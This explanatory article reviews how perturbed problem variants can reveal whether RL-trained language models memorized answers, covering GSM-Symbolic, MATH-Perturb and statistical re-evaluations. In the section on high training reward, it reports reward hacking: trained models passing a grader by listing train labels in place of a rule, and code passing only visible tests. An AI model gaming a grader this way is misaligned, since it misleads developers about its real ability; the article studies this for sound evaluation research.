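# Detecting memorized solutions in reinforcement-learning-trained models with perturbed task variants

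## How reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems can reward memorization

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises with a numerical answer or programming tasks with tests. The model writes solutions, an automatic check accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. The method has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. But the problems come from a finite set, which training often goes through several times, so a model can also raise its score by learning those particular problems instead of the skill needed to solve others like them.

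One way to test whether a model has memorized solutions or learned to solve the problems is to give it perturbed variants, which are slightly altered copies of the problems with known correct answers. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) compare a model that has memorized solutions to a student who does well on practice exercises but fails when they are slightly altered.

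### One training step

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its reward rule gives a fixed amount for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The finite set of problems is called the task pool. At each step, the training program draws some problems from the pool, and the model writes several complete solutions, or rollouts, for each one. A grader, usually a small program but sometimes another model, determines which rollouts earn the reward.

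*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its first reasoning models, reports that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts sampled for each question. In mathematics, DeepSeek's grader compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In programming, it runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because their correctness is hard to determine.

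The update that follows compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. In the algorithm that DeepSeek used, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), each rollout gets an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every word in the correct rollouts and lowers it for every word in the wrong ones. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem at that step.

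Nothing in this arithmetic depends on how the model got to the right answer. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each. A model that has no idea how to do a four-option question, and guesses, will hit the right letter in about 4 rollouts out of 16. Those four get the +1.73, along with whatever bad reasoning came before the letter. The next time the question comes up, that letter is a little more likely, and after enough returns the model may answer correctly every time without having learned any science. (The same update also strengthens good reasoning whenever good reasoning led to the letter. The trouble is that the reward is identical in both cases.)

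### Why the same problems come back

Each problem in the training pool needs a trustworthy answer, and *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for RLVR with less data, describes the cost of obtaining such answers as a fundamental bottleneck. Still, *Accordion* (2026) lists public sources with 207,156 mathematics prompts and 22,016 programming prompts, after removing duplicates but before filtering for difficulty.

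The filtering can remove most of the problems, though. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) pooled about 78,000 open mathematics problems and sampled 8 rollouts for each from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Only 12.2% of the problems, or roughly 9,500, had a mixed result, and the model could learn only from these at that number of rollouts and that length limit. It solved most of the others every time and a few of them never. Programs can generate unlimited new problems, but Lu and colleagues note that these programs cover a limited set of domains and often vary only the surface of a fixed pattern.

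So developers reuse the problems they have, and each pass through the whole pool is called an epoch. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 1.6 epochs, while *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) reports six epochs over 7,500 competition problems with 8 rollouts per problem in each epoch, or 48 attempts at every problem. The training run in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) drew 128 problems per step for 460 steps from a pool of about 17,000, or more than three epochs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run of 13 epochs in which the reward on held-out problems fell below the training reward, which is consistent with overfitting.

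### What a high training reward can hide

Training reward is the model's average score on problems from the pool. A model that scores well on a problem may have learned any of four things.

It may have learned the final answer to that problem, and produce it whatever the reasoning above it looks like. It may have learned a fixed solution path, a sequence of operations that it sets off whenever it recognizes the problem, without checking that the path suits the question. Both are memorized solutions in the sense that matters here: correct responses that depend on having met the problem, and that fail when someone changes the problem without making it harder. (*Memorization* often has a narrower meaning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) reserves it for near-exact reproduction of text the model has seen before. That is too narrow for RLVR, where the model may never see a written solution other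 than its own, and can hold on to an answer while wording the solution differently each time.)

The model may instead have learned a quirk of the grader. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) explains that a grader that runs only the tests visible to the model can reward code that does not do the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler case in puzzles about trains. The model sees a few trains, some of them eastbound, and has to find the rule, for example that a train goes east if it carries a red car. Some models trained with RLVR listed each train's direction instead of giving a rule, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound." The list passed because the grader checked only whether each train got the right label. The same trick works on every puzzle that this grader marks.

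Or the model may have learned a general method, which is what the developer wanted.

Training reward alone does not show whether a model has memorized answers or learned skills that transfer to other problems. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained small models on only 8 mathematics problems and noted when each run first came within 1% of its highest reward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model, reached that point in 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an Alibaba model with extra mathematical pretraining, took 302. By then, Llama had gained 10.8 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 competition problems, and Qwen had gained 29.7. The model whose reward rose faster had learned less that transferred, though it had still learned something.

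In a second experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct answers to up to 90% of the training problems with wrong ones. Llama's training reward in mathematics followed nearly the same curve whatever the share of wrong answers, while its test results got worse once half or more were wrong. The wrong answers were the model's own most frequent mistakes, which probably made them easy to learn. Even so, a reward curve that looks the same when most of the answers are wrong is poor evidence that the model is learning mathematics.

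Pool overfitting is improvement on the training pool that does not carry over to equally hard problems outside it. A held-out test can reveal this overfitting, provided the test problems did not appear elsewhere in the model's training data.

### Recall from before the training

Language models have often been trained on benchmark problems before reinforcement learning begins. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, uses enormous amounts of web text, and popular benchmarks are on the web with their solutions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's rate of exact completion was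 zero.

Reinforcement learning can prompt a model to retrieve memorized solutions without teaching it anything new. Random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, noticeably raised Qwen's score on MATH-500. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They conclude that the random rewards had mostly prompted the model to retrieve what it already knew. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this conclusion with evidence from the model's internals, tracing the retrieval to a trigger in particular middle layers.

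Pretraining directly raises the probability of the text the model is trained on, so an unusually high probability is a clue that the model has seen a passage. RLVR instead raises the probability of the model's own outputs that earned a reward. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* that this removes the clue most existing detectors rely on, and in their tests those detectors did little better than guessing. To isolate the reinforcement-learning stage, they used problems that pretraining could hardly have covered, either newly published competition problems or newly generated logic puzzles, and trained on only some of them.

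For older problems, the simplest precaution is to test the model on the same originals and variants before RLVR starts. Any recall found then did not come from RLVR. The partial-problem test is also useful, but a negative result does not prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), who also used this test, warn in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that it can miss problems that overlap in meaning but not in wording.

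### Three ways to alter a problem

One example problem is *Maya buys 4 boxes of pencils with 12 pencils in each box. She gives away 7 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?* The answer is 4 × 12 − 7 = 41.

Rewording a problem changes its sentences but keeps its facts. A reworded version might read, *A box holds 12 pencils. Maya, who has bought 4 of these boxes, hands 7 pencils to her friends. How many remain?* The answer is still 41. Only a model whose memory depends on the exact wording should fail. A model that recognizes the reworded problem can still answer 41 from memory.

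Renumbering changes the quantities but keeps the method. With 6 boxes of 15 pencils and 11 given away, the answer becomes 79. A model can still solve the problem with memorized steps (multiply, then subtract), but not with a memorized answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of this sort, built from symbolic templates. A template for Maya's problem would have *a* boxes of *b* pencils, *c* given away, the condition *c* < *a* × *b*, and the answer *a* × *b* − *c*. Rewording and renumbering are both simple perturbations because the original method still works.

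A structural change makes the original method give the wrong answer. *She gives away 7 pencils from each box* adds three words and changes the answer to 4 × (12 − 7) = 20. A model that repeats the old method, 4 × 12 − 7, still outputs 41. The perturbation is "hard" because it invalidates the old method. The new problem need not be much more difficult, and for a fair test it should not be.

| What the model learned | Reworded (answer 41) | Renumbered (answer 79) | Structure changed (answer 20) |
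|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer | Correct, unless recall depends on the wording | Wrong | Wrong |
| A fixed solution path | Correct, unless recall depends on the wording | Correct | Wrong |
| A quirk of the grader | Usually accepted | Usually accepted | Usually accepted |
| A general method | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Real models don't follow this ordering neatly, but there is some evidence for it. Xie and colleagues trained two models on logic puzzles with supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, and found that the models failed more often after changes to a puzzle's logic than after changes to its language. Testing only on reworded problems would have missed much of the memorization.

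The row for grader quirks needs a different kind of test. Helff and colleagues graded the model's original output a second time, against a copy of the puzzle with the trains renamed. Renaming the trains makes a list of the old names fail without affecting a rule about red cars. If they had shown the model the renamed puzzle instead, it could have listed the new names and passed.

### The perturbation gap

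The perturbation gap is accuracy on the original problems minus accuracy on their perturbed variants. If a model solves 80% of the originals and 70% of the variants, the gap is 10 percentage points. The share of problems the model memorized may be quite different from 10%.

Accuracy may fall on the variants because they are harder. If renumbering turns 4 boxes of 12 pencils into 47 boxes of 386, even a model with a general method will make more multiplication errors. Suppose a set of control problems, of the same kind and difficulty but never used in training, is altered in the same way, and accuracy on them falls from 65% to 55%. Memorization of the pool cannot explain this gap, which is also 10 points. Subtracting it from the first gap gives the double difference, here zero. Changes can also make problems harder in less obvious ways. When Xie and colleagues redefined the knights in their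 puzzles as liars, accuracy dropped almost to zero, and they suspect that the models kept associating knights with honesty. A gap like that can come from habits the models learned long before they trained on the puzzles.

Chance can also produce a gap between scores on original and altered problems. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues that many evaluations lack the statistics to support their conclusions, and this mistake is easy to make with small perturbation tests. Suppose a model solves 40 of 50 original problems and 35 of their variants, which is again a 10-point gap, and that it solves 8 problems only in the original form and 3 only in the altered form. If each of those 11 problems were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 23% of the time. With 500 problems and the same proportions,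 it would occur less than once in 100,000 times.

The way problems are chosen can also create a gap between scores on originals and variants by chance. Suppose a model has memorized nothing and solves each problem in 70% of its attempts. If an evaluator samples one rollout per problem, keeps the problems the model got right, and writes variants of those, the originals score 100% by construction and the variants score 70%. Sampling new rollouts for the originals after choosing them removes this 30-point gap.

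## Accuracy drops on altered benchmark problems

The simplest study design compares a finished model's accuracy on a public benchmark with its accuracy on altered copies of the same problems. This requires no access to the model's training. Since 2024, researchers have argued over whether the accuracy drops on one benchmark come from memorization, harder variants or chance.

### Turning a problem into a template

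Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, built the GSM-Symbolic benchmark by turning 100 test problems from GSM8K into symbolic templates. GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only the four arithmetic operations.

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print one of these templates in full. A cook peels *p* shrimps a minute and then sautés them in batches of *b*, with each batch taking *t* minutes. The solver has to work out how long she needs for *n* shrimps. The template allows these values:

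- *p*: any whole number from 4 to 15
- *b*: 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 50
- *t*: any whole number from 5 to 20
- *n*: 60, 70, 80 and so on up to 200

The cook's name and the food can change too. The answer is *n* ÷ *p* + (*n* ÷ *b*) × *t*, and both *p* and *b* must divide *n* exactly so that the answer is a whole number.

With *p* = 6, *b* = 30, *t* = 10 and *n* = 90, peeling takes 90 ÷ 6 = 15 minutes and three batches of 10 minutes take 30, for a total of 45. With *p* = 8, *b* = 40, *t* = 15 and *n* = 160, peeling takes 20 minutes and four batches take 60, for a total of 80.

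The two divisibility conditions rule out most combinations. Of the 20,160 ways to pick four numbers from these ranges, only 2,096 are valid. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore made the ranges slightly wider than the numbers in GSM8K would suggest, so that they would have enough variants.

They also checked the templates for mistakes. Software confirmed that none of the original values remained in the template's text, that those values met the conditions, and that the formula gave the original answer. People then read ten random variants of each template. After testing the models, the researchers reread every question that fewer than two models had solved.

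### The drops reported in 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants from each of the 100 templates, for 5,000 problems in all. They divided the problems into 50 sets of 100, each containing one variant from every template, and tested 25 models. Every prompt began with eight solved examples and an instruction to reason step by step.

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the originals than the middle of their range of scores on the 50 variant sets. The median perturbation gap was about 6 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% on the originals to an average of 82.1% on the variants. OpenAI's GPT-4o barely changed (95% to 94.9%), and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did slightly better on the variants. Scores also varied a lot between sets, even though every set required the same reasoning steps. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 points apart.

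The largest drop, 24.4 points for Google's Gemma-7b, is probably a mistake. In the published results, five base models have variant scores and standard deviations identical to those of their instruction-tuned versions, which looks like a copying error. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reports a rerun of Gemma-7b in which accuracy fell by 0.3 points on the variants.

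Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed names and numbers separately. When they changed only the names, the models' scores on the original problems were much closer to the middle of their scores on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more. So the models were probably not relying much on the exact wording of the originals. They may have remembered answers or intermediate results, but they may also have found the new arithmetic harder.

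Some months earlier, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) had introduced a similar benchmark for harder mathematics in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*. They rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, as short programs that produce new versions on demand. The "reasoning gaps" they reported, 58% to 80%, are not directly comparable with the 6-point drop. They counted a problem as solved only if the model got the original and all three new versions right, and they expressed the gap as a share of the original accuracy. A model that had memorized nothing and had an independent 70% chance of solving any version would solve 70% of the originals but get all four versions right only 24% of the time, which is a reasoning gap of 66%.

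One of their observations is better evidence of memorization. For some problems, models gave the answer in the benchmark's key even though the key was wrong, and the match disappeared on corrected versions. The equation √(3x+6) = x + 2, for instance, has the solutions −2 and 1, and the key listed only 1. (A model could overlook −2 without any help from the key, so a single match like this proves little.)

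### Irrelevant clauses

The most widely quoted result from GSM-Symbolic comes from problems with an added clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

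Accuracy fell sharply on these problems. Phi-3-mini went from 85% on the originals to 18%, GPT-4o from 95% to 63.1%, and o1-preview, the strongest model on these problems, from 96% to 77.4%. Some models did no better when the prompt included eight solved variants of the same question without the extra clause.

This is a real weakness, but it is poor evidence that the models had memorized the benchmark. To get 185, a model has to calculate from the numbers in the problem. It seems to have learned to use every number it is given, a habit it could have picked up from any collection of school exercises. Some of the extra clauses are also ambiguous. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, so models that left out the donated items were marked wrong, though a careful human reader might also leave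 them out.

### Could the drops be chance?

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the differences could be due to chance by comparing each model's scores on the 50 altered sets with its score on the original problems. The differences were significant for nearly all the models in that analysis, though not for Llama3-8B and GPT-4o. But they treated the original score as exact, even though it came from just one answer to each of 100 problems.

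Phi-3.5-mini scored 5.9 points higher on the original problems than its average across the 50 sets, and its scores on those sets had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If the model has no memory of the originals, they are effectively a 51st set from the same templates, and a set should score that far above average about once in 25 times. The gap would look almost impossible if it were compared with the uncertainty in the average, which is only about half a point, instead of the spread among sets.

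Ivanova and colleagues made a related objection in ICLR Blogposts, arguing that a fair test has to allow for chance in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under those assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a model that understands a grade-school problem should solve it whatever names it uses, and a model that doesn't should fail every time, so variation is a sign of weak reasoning. That may be a reasonable standard for reasoning, but it does not help much with detecting memorization, because a model that makes occasional errors equally often on originals and variants would also fall short of it.

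Adding more variants of the same templates does not fix the problem, because variants of one template share the same story, steps and traps. A model that solves one will usually solve the others, so 50 variants of each of 100 templates provide less information than 5,000 independent problems. Długosz and colleagues found that, for 56% of the templates, gemma-2-27b-it got the original and all 50 variants right or got all of them wrong.

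A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information is left:

effective number of observations = *N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *m* is the number of variants per template, and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to variants of the same template. With 5,000 answers, 50 variants per template and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 196. The comparison also requires the original problems, and generating more variants does not increase their number beyond 100.

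### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz and colleagues repeated the main test on 20 of the 25 models, all with open weights and between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They left out OpenAI's four models, and one Microsoft model that they could not get to run. For each remaining model they fitted a mixed model, a statistical method that gives every template its own level of difficulty:

log(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) = baseline + variant effect + template effect

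*P* is the probability of a correct answer. The template effect captures how hard each problem is for the model, and the variant effect is the remaining difference between originals and variants. The uncertainty in this difference was estimated from 2,000 random resamples of whole templates, which keeps all the answers to a template together.

Only 8 of the 20 models had a significant variant effect, one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Testing 20 models this way would be expected to produce about one false alarm, so the researchers also applied a stricter threshold that allows for multiple tests. Only phi-2, a small Microsoft model, passed it. Its accuracy fell from 60% to 39.7%.

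The other drops may still be real. Accuracy was lower on the variants for 19 of the 20 models, and the median drop, 5.8 points, is almost the same as in 2024. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of 5 points can easily fall short of statistical significance, and even Llama-3-8B-Instruct's drop of 7.1 points was not significant.

However, the 19 drops are not independent evidence, because all the models took the same 100 original problems. If those problems are slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model will do worse on the variants. Długosz and colleagues found one way in which the originals are easier.

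### Larger numbers

The variants tend to contain larger whole numbers than the originals. To measure this, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in each question. Maya's pencil problem, with 4 boxes of 12 and 7 given away, scores about 2.5. The renumbered version, with 6 boxes of 15 and 11 given away, scores about 3.0.

They then added this score to the statistical model. Larger numbers were associated with more mistakes in four of the eight language models that had a significant drop in accuracy. After controlling for number size, the variant effect was no longer significant in four of the eight: Phi-3.5-mini, gemma-7b-it, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and gemma-2b.

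However, larger numbers may not fully explain these four drops. The odds of solving a variant divided by the odds of solving an original would be 1 if there were no difference. After the adjustment, this ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59 for Phi-3.5-mini, so number size seems to account for a good part of that model's drop. For gemma-2b, the ratio rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, but the estimate became uncertain enough to miss the 5% threshold for statistical significance.

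Mirzadeh and colleagues had examined arithmetic and dismissed it as the main cause. They counted digits in answers and intermediate results, and found more three-digit values in the variants but no large shift overall. They also showed that Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. Both teams can be right, because in the re-evaluation number size also made no detectable difference to gemma-2-9b with the usual prompt, and most of the models it did affect were smaller or weaker.

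Evidence from other languages also suggests that weak skills can cause a drop after renumbering. MGSM-Pro, a benchmark described on the *Kosei Uemura* page of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, applies the same approach in nine languages, with five versions of each question. Many languages with little training text show large drops when the digits change. Models have probably seen fewer copies of benchmark problems in those languages, so memorization is unlikely to explain the larger drops.

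### Different prompts

Długosz and colleagues also tested the eight affected models with four other prompts, which used the same eight example problems but presented the solutions differently. One only reworded the solutions. Another set them out under headings for the given facts, the quantity to find and the solution. The last two, one with headings and one without, had the model write a short Python program, which a computer then ran to get the answer.

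The table shows the drop in accuracy from originals to variants, in percentage points. A minus sign means the model did better on the variants, and bold marks a significant difference.

| Model | Usual prompt | Reworded | Headings | Code | Code with headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | **20.3** | **8.0** | **17.0** | −3.6 | 2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | **7.6** | 0.2 | 0.8 | **4.4** | 2.9 |
| gemma-2b | **7.0** | **10.1** | −2.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
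| gemma-2-9b | **7.9** | 5.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | **6.9** | 4.3 | 0.3 | −3.9 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | **7.6** | 4.4 | 2.8 | −7.1 | −0.9 |
| gemma-7b-it | **8.2** | −0.6 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | **8.5** | 0.3 | 5.8 | −2.4 | 2.9 |

For five of the eight models (the bottom five rows), the drop was not significant with any of the alternative prompts. A drop that depends so much on how the examples look is weak evidence of what a model can do. Some drops remain sizeable, though, such as gemma-7b-it's 6.4 points with the simpler code prompt.

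A smaller gap can also mean that the prompt made the model worse overall, because low accuracy on the originals leaves little room for a further drop. Llama-3-8B solved 55% of the originals with the usual prompt but only 21% with the reworded examples and 16% with the headings, and often gave no answer.

When phi-2 wrote programs without headings, its accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, while its accuracy on the originals hardly changed. There are two plausible explanations. Długosz and colleagues conclude that phi-2 can work out the steps but is bad at arithmetic, which fits the data. Alternatively, phi-2 could have memorized worked solutions to the originals, recalled their arithmetic, and struggled only with the new numbers. Writing a program would remove that advantage, because the computer does the arithmetic for both the originals and the variants.

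Memorization could also depend on the prompt's format. GSM8K's standard examples are widely used, and a model may recall a solution more easily when the prompt looks familiar. The drops in gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B appeared only with the usual prompt and remained significant after the adjustment for number size. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for them other than learned patterns, though they could not rule out extreme sensitivity to formatting. Testing originals and variants with several prompts is worthwhile because a gap that persists is harder to attribute to one format.

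### Choosing how hard the variants are

The size of a gap also depends on which variants the evaluator picks. Mondorf and colleagues searched for the hardest variants of a template. They estimated a variant's difficulty for a model by comparing the model's internal activations during its response with those during its correct responses to other variants of the same template. Responses with activations far from the usual pattern were more likely to be wrong. A search program changed one name or number at a time, kept the variants with the highest estimated difficulty, and repeated this for 15 rounds.

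The search found accuracy drops up to five times as large as random sampling did. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's accuracy was 9.0% below its score on the original problems when the variants came from the search, and 2.2% below when they were random. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the drops were 17.6% and 9.7%. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had the smallest drop on the variants from the search, at 2.3%.

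These results help show where a model fails, but they are weaker evidence of memorization than results from random variants, because the search favors variants that the model is likely to get wrong. Even a model that had never seen a benchmark problem would show a gap. Mondorf and colleagues mention contamination as one possible explanation for the drop in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but their comparison cannot separate the effect of contamination from that of ordinary difficulty.

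To make variants as hard as the originals, an evaluator can start by matching the number of digits and the kinds of arithmetic. The evaluator should not match on the tested model's difficulty scores, because a memorized original will get an easy score from that model. Its matched variants would then be unusually easy, which would shrink the accuracy gap even though the model had memorized the original.

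### Newer models

Irrelevant sentences reduce the accuracy of stronger models much less than that of weaker ones. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, inserted unrelated sentences into GSM8K problems. A single sentence containing numbers lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 97.4% to 95.7%. With twice as many added sentences as original ones, its accuracy was 93.9%. Gemini-2.5-Pro lost about 3 points under the same conditions, while gemma-2-2b-it fell from 63.5% to 12%. On AIME25, a set of much harder competition problems, adding the most sentences lowered o3's accuracy by 8 points.

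Sun and colleagues also deleted the final sentence of each problem, which normally contains the question. Models still gave the expected answer 20% to 40% of the time, and the researchers suggest that the models may be relying on memory. But the missing question is sometimes easy to guess. If a problem says that Josh buys a house, pays for repairs and the house rises in value, the missing question is probably how much profit he made.

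*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) altered the wording, spelling, layout and surrounding text of the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Its 4,473 tests increased in severity, and some included conflicting instructions or unanswerable questions. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 98% of the unaltered problems. It still scored above 96% with rewording, typing errors, changed layouts and irrelevant context, even though the scoring gave more weight to the most heavily altered texts. Gemini-2.5-flash was almost as steady, but irrelevant context lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 89% to 68%.

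These are good results for robustness, but they provide little evidence about memorized answers, because all the variants that still had an answer kept their original numbers and a memorized answer would still be correct. The questions built on an impossible premise are more informative. The three larger models pointed out the problem in only 7% to 8% of cases and otherwise tended to carry out the usual calculation. They seem to follow a fixed solution path, though they may have learned it from school exercises in the training data and not from these 100 problems.

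All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier.

### What a drop says about training

None of these researchers knew which problems the models had trained on, how often, or at what stage. This matters particularly for reinforcement learning. Four of the eight models with significant drops in the re-evaluation (phi-2, gemma-2b, gemma-2-9b and Llama-3-8B) are base models released without any reinforcement learning, so it did not cause their drops.

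The absence of a drop is just as hard to interpret, because a model may have memorized every original problem and still solve the variants using a method it has also learned. The perturbation gap reveals memorization only when the model lacks the skill to solve the problem, and a model that can solve 97% of grade-school problems lacks few of the skills they require. Memorization is therefore easier to detect on harder benchmarks.

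Newer models may also have trained on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and data, and training on such material raises accuracy. When Mondorf and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the hardest variants from some templates, its accuracy on variants from other templates rose from 69.3% to 83%. Srivastava and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by keeping their programs private and planning to release new problem sets every quarter.

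A higher score on variants does not by itself show that a model relies less on memory. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) concludes that a new fine-tuning method reduces this reliance because it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM-Symbolic to 79.6%, compared with 70.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions. But the model may simply have become better at mathematics, in which case its score on the original problems would have risen as well. The gap between the original and variant scores is better evidence than the variant score alone.

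A raw drop in accuracy is still a useful warning, especially if it persists with matched numbers and across several prompts and is much larger than the drops in similar models. A developer can use it to decide which model to examine more closely. To find out whether training on particular problems caused the drop, the developer also needs control problems or a version of the model from before that training.

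## Comparisons that include untrained problems or untrained models

The MATH-Perturb and VAR-MATH benchmarks include the data needed to compare a model's accuracy drop with its drop on problems it did not train on, or with an earlier version's drop. Except in one very clear case, these comparisons provide much weaker evidence of memorization than the reported drops alone suggest.

### How the double difference works

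The double difference compares the perturbation gaps on trained and control problems:

double difference = (trained originals − trained variants) − (control originals − control variants)

Suppose a model's skill alone would solve 50% of both the trained problems and the untrained control problems. Memorization adds 15 points on the trained originals only, and altering the problems lowers accuracy by 6 points in both groups. Accuracy then falls from 65% to 44% on the trained problems, a gap of 21 points, and from 50% to 44% on the control problems, a gap of 6. The double difference is 21 minus 6, or 15 points, which is the amount memorization contributed. The subtraction removes the effect of the variants' extra difficulty because it is the same in both gaps. Economists use the same calculation, called "difference in differences", to estimate the effects of policies.

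The cancellation assumes that the alterations make the trained problems and the control problems harder by about the same amount. If they make the trained problems harder by more, the difference will look like memorization. It also assumes that the model hasn't memorized the controls. If it has memorized both groups equally well, the double difference is zero despite the memorization.

The comparison also requires that memorization not help with the variants. A model that has learned a fixed solution path for each trained problem will do better on renumbered versions of those problems too. If this added 10 points to the score on the trained variants in the example, the double difference would fall from 15 to 5.

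A control group that scores near zero on the original problems can also hide the variants' extra difficulty, because an accuracy of 5% cannot fall by 15 points.

### Simple perturbations of the MATH problems

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Of these, 164 come from MATH's training split, which developers are free to train on, and 115 come from its test split, which they are supposed to keep for evaluation. The test-split problems can therefore serve as controls.

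Twelve PhD students with strong backgrounds in mathematics wrote one simple and one hard perturbation of each problem. They changed as little text as they could and made sure every variant had a different answer from the original, so a memorized answer would always be wrong. A second annotator checked each answer. The 18 models received no worked examples. They also had no code interpreter, because a short brute-force program would have solved many of the problems.

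The table gives accuracy (in percent) for seven of the models on the original problems and their simple variants. The double differences and their rough standard errors follow from the published accuracies.

| Model | Training split, original | Training split, simple | Test split, original | Test split, simple | Double difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 27.6 | 5.3 |
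| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.3 | 26.1 | 11.5 | 7.9 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash-thinking | 92.7 | 87.8 | 92.2 | 95.7 | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| Deepseek-math-7b-rl | 42.7 | 35.4 | 29.6 | 30.4 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 59.1 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 53.9 | 4.8 | 8.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 97.4 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 55.5 | 56.7 | 59.1 | 53.0 | −7.3 | 8.5 |

The standard error is the typical size of a chance error in the double difference. A rough version treats the four accuracies as independent:

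standard error = √(sum of *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n* over the four accuracies)

Here *p* is an accuracy written as a fraction and *n* is the number of problems it was measured on, either 164 or 115. By the usual rule of thumb, a result should be about two standard errors from zero to be taken seriously. MetaMath's result is more than five standard errors from zero, while Deepseek-math-7b-rl's is one.

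This version probably overstates the error, because a model that solves an original will often solve its variant too. If the correlation between original and variant results were 0.5, the standard error for Deepseek-math-7b-rl would fall from 8.1 to about 5.7. Its double difference of 8.2 would still not be clearly different from zero. An exact calculation needs the results for each problem, not just the averages.

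The MetaMath result is hard to explain without memorization. The model's accuracy was 27 points higher on the original training-split problems than on the original test-split ones, and this advantage disappeared after simple perturbations. MetaMath solved only 6 of the 115 original test-split problems, so its accuracy there could hardly have fallen even if the perturbations made the problems harder. But for the other 17 models, the average gap between originals and variants on the test split was only 0.3 points, so extra difficulty is unlikely to explain MetaMath's 25-point drop on the training split.

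MetaMath was trained with supervised fine-tuning on questions generated from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. The result therefore shows that the double difference can detect memorization in a model heavily exposed to the problems, but it is not evidence about reinforcement learning.

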